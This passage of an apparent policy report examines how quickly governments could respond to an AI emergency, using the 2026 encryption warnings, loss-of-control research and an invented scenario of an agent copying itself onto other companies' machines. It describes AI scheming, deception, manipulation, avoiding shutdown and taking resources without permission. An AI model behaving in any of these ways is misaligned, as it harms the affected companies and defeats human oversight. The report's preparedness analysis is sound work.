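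A new office also costs money and takes time to build. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the under secretary, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar worry about a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little effect unless the agency had enough staff to test models on time.

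The competing bills could give developers different deadlines for reporting the same incident, 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act and 15 days under the Kill Switch Act. Nathaniel Moran, one of the Kill Switch Act's two sponsors, also favours a separate incident-reporting bill, which he thinks could more easily win support from both parties, according to the news site PYMNTS. New York's law partly addresses the conflict by letting the state's new office accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from passing new laws on the subject. A single federal system would be simpler, but if Congress blocks the states before that system is working, there may be nobody to receive the reports.

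### A single official and agreements drafted in advance

In the Oman Observer, Easterly calls for a weekly council of technical leaders from the AI companies and senior security officials. Her proposal would need neither a new agency nor a new law. The council would examine incidents and near misses, ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and send a classified assessment to one White House official. That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and take the gravest risks to the president.

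Her model is a partnership she ran at CISA, in which competing companies shared information about threats. Her proposal would partly duplicate existing efforts, since CISA already has that partnership and the June executive order set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. But neither seems to make a single person responsible for deciding what to do next, which is the more valuable half of her proposal.

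Another weakness is that Easterly's official could call a meeting but apparently could not order a developer to stop a model. The principal federal official in Katrina had similarly limited authority. Easterly's official would be more effective with direct access to someone who could sign such an order at any hour.

Chatham House recommends drafting agreements before a crisis so that governments don't have to start negotiations from scratch. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of certain greenhouse gases. A US-led draft had been ready for years, and governments adopted it when political conditions allowed. Chatham House proposes fixing the core of each agreement in advance and leaving other parts open, so that officials can adapt the agreement to the crisis.

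The institute also wants emergency powers that take effect automatically when certain conditions are met. Governments could then demand data from companies or impose temporary restrictions, under judicial oversight and transparency rules. Automatic triggers would reduce delay, but they work only if the people who write them foresee roughly the right event. The hijack protocol in place on 11 September was designed for a different kind of hijacking. Drafting agreements in advance is safer because an unused draft does little harm, although it cannot create the political will to sign it.

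Australia is debating whether AI needs its own crisis plan. The government wants to handle AI incidents under its existing crisis framework, which avoids creating a second set of committees. The Strategist objects that the closest existing category, cyber incidents, covers only threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. If a model coaches someone through making a biological weapon, no system has been breached, so the wrong minister might lead the response and call in the wrong experts. A short annex to the existing plan, naming who leads and who can authorise each step, would probably meet this objection with much less work than a separate system.

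All these proposals risk overreach, since a government could use emergency powers to punish a company it disliked or to control a technology it wanted for itself. Because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, some observers suspected that the administration had singled the company out in June. But Lawfare argues that improvising can also lead to overreach. After Mythos showed how capable such models had become, one senior White House adviser proposed that developers prove every model safe before release, as drug companies must. Officials with a limited, tested power to pause one model for a few days would have less reason to seek such a sweeping rule.

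## Which of these delays an AI emergency would meet

In 2026 the US government had to handle a warning about AI that had some features of an emergency. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, so this was a much milder test than 11 September or Katrina. But the episode is evidence of how a warning gets from AI companies to officials, and of who can then decide what to do.

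### The encryption warnings

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly enough to read a protected message. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that at least three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) were making much faster progress on this mathematics than they had expected. The companies told the NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, about this progress in private talks that had been going on since the summer. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

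The administration asked the companies to pause the work. VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did, but two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The sources said Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google since November.

The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued on 5 December does not mention a pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause probably did happen, since The New York Times had reported it too, but nobody has published its terms.

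Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described how the public found out.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a theoretical attack on one family of newer encryption methods, designed to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers call the attack impractical |
| 2 December | The NSA tells the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer methods. Eight technology companies back the call |
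| 2 December | The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office jointly deny any "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they separately found weaknesses in encryption now in use, unrelated to the attack of 30 November |

The NSA's notice, reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, described a "significant threat". Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that the matter was a big deal, but that he could not give all the details. The price of bitcoin plunged. The official messages were compatible, because adversaries can store encrypted data today and read it once an attack becomes practical. But even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

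Outsiders cannot measure how long the companies took to recognise or report the problem, because the companies say they reported it "promptly" but are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries. If the talks began before the end of summer, the public notice came at least ten weeks later.

Delivery will take far longer. In June President Trump gave agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. So even the companies that understand the problem best may need another six months.

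The companies controlled the research, and the NSA could only ask them to stop. The request worked because the companies agreed, and it is unclear what officials could have done if one had refused. The NSA is now considering rules that would give it a first look at significant findings, require security clearances for sensitive work and limit what customers can do with the models. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that such decisions belonged to the government.

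### Information, plans and proof

In the historical cases, the people with the information usually could not act on it. This problem would disappear in some AI emergencies, because a developer that sees its own model misbehaving can switch it off, but it would get worse in others. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion of summer 2026 before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. In the encryption case, the companies found the weaknesses, but banks, agencies and website operators each have to replace their own systems.

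Officials also depend on developers to tell them that something is wrong. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found that detection relies on developers' tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Detection is harder still for open models, which people can run and modify with little oversight. The researchers found no agreement on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. They recommended that governments and developers adopt a shared definition and criteria for detection, and that governments track large computing resources.

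Secrecy could make the problem worse. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the encryption work, which is a good reason to limit access. But one of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could find their own research classified and lose access to it. The NSA's restrictions before 11 September similarly kept its reports from FBI agents who could have used them.

Agencies in the earlier crises often had a plan for the wrong event, but the United States still has no national plan for an AI emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) pointed out this gap more than two years ago, when the government's National Preparedness Report did not cover risks from AI. The paper examined three scenarios: a model escaping control as it speeds up AI research, a foreign power stealing a model, and users getting around a model's safeguards to develop biological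 weapons. Each would require different experts and first steps, so the paper recommended a formal plan for each kind of threat, with triggers agreed in advance.

By late 2025 the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, called it an ambitious foundation but a high-level blueprint, with open questions about who had the authority to carry it out. A detailed plan would again risk preparing for the wrong event. That seems a smaller risk than having no detailed plan, as long as the plan settles who can act in an incident that nobody predicted.

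Waiting for confirmation is likely to be a worse problem in a loss of control over AI than it was in Katrina. A helicopter crew can see whether a levee has broken, but an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers might be following a bad instruction, being used by a criminal or acting against its developer's wishes. Somani and colleagues found "no clear thresholds" for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and companies' safety frameworks differ on how to raise the alarm. The researchers recommended that developers write clear procedures for raising it and practise them regularly.

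Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, tried to fill part of this gap for the Institute for Security and Technology. They borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks, and chose seven behaviours to watch for:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate
- manipulating users or operators
- deceiving people
- acting to avoid shutdown or correction
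- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time.

The paper reports that all seven have already appeared in research and in products in use. It rates the overall danger on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, researchers have seen warning signs only in experiments. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real products, and level 3 means a consistent pattern across products. At level 4, incidents are widespread and the harm is measurable. At level 5, attempts to correct the system no longer work.

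A common scale would help a worried engineer explain a problem to an official. It suits a danger that builds slowly, which the paper describes as most likely. In a fast incident, the rating would lag behind events because the higher levels describe harm that has already happened. Even in a slow incident, the scale would speed up decisions only if each level required a particular official to take a particular step.

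The encryption case gives some reason for optimism. Officials asked for a pause because the companies thought they might be able to break encryption, even though no one had done so yet. The NSA employs people who can judge the mathematics, which may have made it easier for officials to ask for this, but few officials could judge a report that a model was pursuing its own goals.

### Permission, requests and suppliers

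Sequential approvals would hardly slow a company that paused its own model. They would matter much more if officials had to disconnect part of the internet or shut down a power station. Those steps could kill people, so it might be better for officials to take longer and decide carefully.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes settling some of these approvals in advance. It separates accidental losses of control, such as automated systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system deliberately works against human control. For accidents, it recommends "circuit-breakers", automatic interruptions that people can quickly reset, like the trading halts used during a stock market crash. For an adversarial system, it recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, which would need the kind of authorisation governments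 use in national security.

He sorts the responses into three classes.

| Class | Accidental loss of control | Adversarial loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing up national networks | Shutting down networks, denying the system computing power |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity, despite catastrophic side effects |

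Automatic circuit-breakers would remove most of the decision delay in small incidents. They work well for fast failures, but Gruetzemacher also counts gradual dependence on AI as an accidental loss of control, and it is hard to see what would trip a breaker in that case.

The framework leaves out detection and verification, and Gruetzemacher thinks a response should work even when these are poor. That is doubtful, because officials must know whether an incident is accidental or adversarial to choose the right column of the framework. On 11 September, the military sent fighters after the wrong planes because of similar confusion about what was happening.

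Incidents that cross borders could also require approval from foreign governments. Chatham House suggests relying on international bodies that can act within their existing mandates. The Financial Stability Board, for example, already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis and could extend them to a financial shock caused by AI.

During Katrina, FEMA waited for states to ask for help. An AI emergency would probably meet a similar delay, because officials would mostly be waiting for companies to volunteer information. Anthropic and OpenAI did so over encryption, but a company that fears bad publicity might not. In the loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, some of the developer's employees can see the danger but do not know whom in government to contact.

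Wasil and colleagues proposed that officials interview employees regularly, staff a hotline with AI security experts and place inspectors inside companies, as happens at nuclear power plants. Somani and colleagues suggested that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Inspectors would help most with early notification, because they could tell officials about a problem before the company had decided whether it counted as an incident. Companies would have to trust inspectors with valuable secrets, and the government would have to find enough people who understood what they were inspecting.

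Such people are scarce, so reliance on one supplier would probably get worse. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models for dangerous weaknesses and deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. The CDC had a similar monopoly on COVID-19 tests until the end of February 2020. The NSA is far larger than Stephen Lindstrom's laboratory, but two emergencies at once could still stretch it. It also breaks other countries' codes, so it has its own reasons to see new weaknesses early and keep them secret.

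Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses independently, so a mistake or a cover-up at one company would not necessarily have left the government uninformed. But if an incident involves a single model, its developer may be the only organisation that understands it.

Officials today would again be unsure who decides. The encryption case involved the NSA, CAISI, CISA and the White House, and the Commerce Department has traditionally controlled exports of cryptography. VandeHei also reports that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a "secret regulatory regime".

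A secret arrangement can work quickly while the same few people are in charge, but anyone else would struggle to use it in an emergency. An engineer at a smaller company would not know whom to call, and outsiders could not check whether the government was treating companies fairly. Trump has put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a task force on the most advanced AI. Clayton oversees the NSA, so he might become the one person responsible for following an incident, but he would still need someone with the legal power to give orders to a company.

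### An opponent that adapts, and faster help

An adversarial AI system, or a person misusing one, might keep changing tactics as responders acted, whereas a hurricane cannot react to a response and the hijackers of 11 September had little time to do so. Gruetzemacher therefore divides the response into containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. He argues that if officials restored computers and networks after containment alone, they would face the same emergency again.

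This makes a premature all-clear more dangerous than in the earlier crises. Officials could see when the Superdome was empty after Katrina. But after an adversarial loss of control, they might have to keep important services switched off while experts checked that the threat had gone, with hospitals and businesses pressing to reopen. Somani and colleagues think that ordinary cybersecurity tools are essential but may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They think better containment will require progress in AI safety research and stronger security against model theft.

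An AI agent and its developer can both act at software speed, but the encryption case shows that some responses to software problems are slow. Organisations have to find every system that uses the old methods, replace it and check that everything still works. For systems they cannot upgrade yet, the NSA suggests using larger versions of established methods as a stopgap.

Responders in an AI emergency could use AI systems, which responders in 2001 and 2005 did not have. A model could search thousands of computer logs, compare reports from different agencies or draft an order before the lawyers had met. In August 2001, software that searched every agency's records might have linked Mihdhar's visa to Hazmi's flight in minutes, if the rules had allowed it access. AI would need the same access now, and reading a report faster would not help an official who has not received it or has no power to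 act on it.

It is also uncertain how well these tools would work in a crisis. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, by Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, lists as an open research question whether language models can effectively support emergency managers. If responders' best tool comes from the developer whose model is causing the trouble, they might also lose it in the shutdown, as cyber defenders did when Anthropic switched off its models in June 2026.

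### Crisis exercises

Before Katrina, the Hurricane Pam exercise predicted much of what went wrong. Exercises could also predict much of what would go wrong in an AI emergency, and several organisations have begun to run them.

Members of the Institute for Security and Technology's working group of technical and policy experts suspected that policymakers had little idea of what a loss of control was or could involve. To test this, the institute included elements of such an incident in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed "a very real knowledge and perception gap" about the consequences. The organisers were looking for this gap, so the result would be more convincing if others found the same. But it fits the finding by Somani and colleagues that governments lack a common framework for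 analysing the danger.

RAND has been running a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. They receive a scenario involving an acute national or economic security crisis and must recommend a US government response.

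This design tests a part of the response that was rarely the slowest in the historical cases. By the time the cabinet meets, someone has already recognised the problem and reported it. A more revealing drill might begin at three in the morning, with a junior engineer at an AI company who notices something odd and has to find the right official. Wasil and colleagues recommended regular drills so that the government could test and correct its arrangements.

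### A weekend incident

An invented example shows how the four delays might add up. A developer rents out AI agents that manage computers for other businesses. One agent receives a badly worded instruction to find more computing power and starts running copies of itself on machines at companies that never agreed to this.

| Delay | Assumed time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 30 hours | At 02:00 on Saturday, security staff at one company notice strange activity. They suspect criminals, and realise only at 08:00 on Sunday that an AI agent is responsible |
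| Notification | 10 hours | The staff call the developer, which stops the agents on its own computers. After consulting lawyers, it tells federal officials at 18:00 that others are running at two cloud companies |
| Decision | 12 hours | The cloud companies want a legal order before they cut off customers. Officials spend the night working out who can issue one, and do so at 06:00 on Monday |
| Delivery | 6 hours | The cloud companies move two hospitals' records to safe machines, then shut down the affected ones by noon |

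The total is:

30 hours (recognition) + 10 (notification) + 12 (decision) + 6 (delivery) = 58 hours.

Suppose the agent had spread to ten machines by the first alarm, and the number doubled every 12 hours. By noon on Monday, 58 hours later, it would have spread to 10 × 2^(58/12), or about 285 machines. If the cloud companies had agreed beforehand to pause suspicious machines at an official's request, the decision might have taken one hour. The total delay would then have been 47 hours, and the agent would have spread to about 150 machines.

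Recognition is the most uncertain of the four steps. It might take an hour if the activity clearly pointed to the developer's agents, and the number of machines would then reach only about 53. It could also plausibly take four days, since OpenAI needed several days in the Hugging Face case. The number would then be almost 13,000, and no improvement in the other three steps could make up for that.

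The doubling time is also a guess, and it matters even more than the delays. If the number doubled every ten days, it would grow by only 18 percent in 58 hours, and the government could take its time. If it doubled every hour, the agent would run out of machines long before Monday, and only an automatic limit could have stopped it. Much of the disagreement about AI emergencies is about which of these speeds to expect.

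### The case for patience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world slowly, like electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades. A better model does not change much until companies have built products with it, customers have adopted them and organisations have changed how they work. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Organisations are especially cautious where a mistake could kill someone. On this view, ordinary institutions would have time to adapt.

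Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. They distrust policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, arguing that these concentrate power and create single points of failure. The CDC's test kit fits the concern about single points of failure, because one faulty product delayed testing across the country.

The encryption case partly supports them. The companies' discoveries came faster than expected, but months later there was still no immediate threat to the public. The companies reported the weaknesses, experts at an existing agency assessed them, and the government issued advice. VandeHei called the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who take loss of control very seriously, also think it would most likely emerge gradually.

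But a technology that people adopt slowly can still fail quickly. Airlines took decades to become part of ordinary life, and the attacks of 11 September took less than two hours. Even if hospitals and utilities adopt AI slowly and carefully, they could all lose it, or suffer from the same flaw, on the same day.

Defences spread slowly too. An attacker who learned to break a common encryption method could immediately attack anyone still using it. Replacing that method everywhere will take years, as the government's 2035 deadline implies. Each month of delay lets adversaries store more encrypted data to read later, which is a risk for data that must stay secret for a long time.

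The historical cases also show that governments can respond late even to slow problems. The CIA had twenty months to tell the FBI about Mihdhar's visa, and New Orleans had a year after the Pam exercise to arrange transport for people without cars. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that institutions will usually have time to adapt to AI, but a government that expects slow change may feel little pressure to use that time to write plans or name who is in charge.

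Sceptics can also argue that a hasty shutdown might do more harm than the incident. Gruetzemacher accepts that his stronger measures would do extreme damage. A long power cut could stop medical equipment and interrupt supplies of food and medicine. He answers that governments should stockpile food and medicine and arrange backup power in advance. A shutdown would then do less damage, and officials would be more willing to order one when they needed it.

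How long a shutdown lasts makes a large difference. Suppose an incident would cause $10 billion of damage if nobody stopped it, and that switching off the model would prevent all of it. A one-day shutdown that costs $200 million is worth ordering if the chance that the threat is real is above 2 percent:

$200 million ÷ $10 billion = 2%.

If the shutdown lasts 30 days and costs $6 billion, the chance has to be above 60 percent. Officials could therefore reasonably order a short pause on weak evidence, but they should need much stronger evidence to extend it. The calculation overstates the case for shutdowns, since some would prevent only part of the harm, and the cost could rise faster than the number of days as hospitals and businesses ran out of alternatives.

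Another difficulty with pausing research is that rivals may carry on. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the work that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", he said. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic lost nearly two months of work to the pause, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. The US government tried and failed to control strong encryption in the 1990s.

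These are good arguments against a long or secret ban, but they are less persuasive against a brief pause that gives officials time to assess a discovery and warn those who need to protect themselves. Geo News reports that Google and the software group Mozilla sped up their moves to stronger encryption after the public warning. The longer a pause lasts without such a warning, the less defenders gain from it, because they cannot prepare for a weakness they don't know about.
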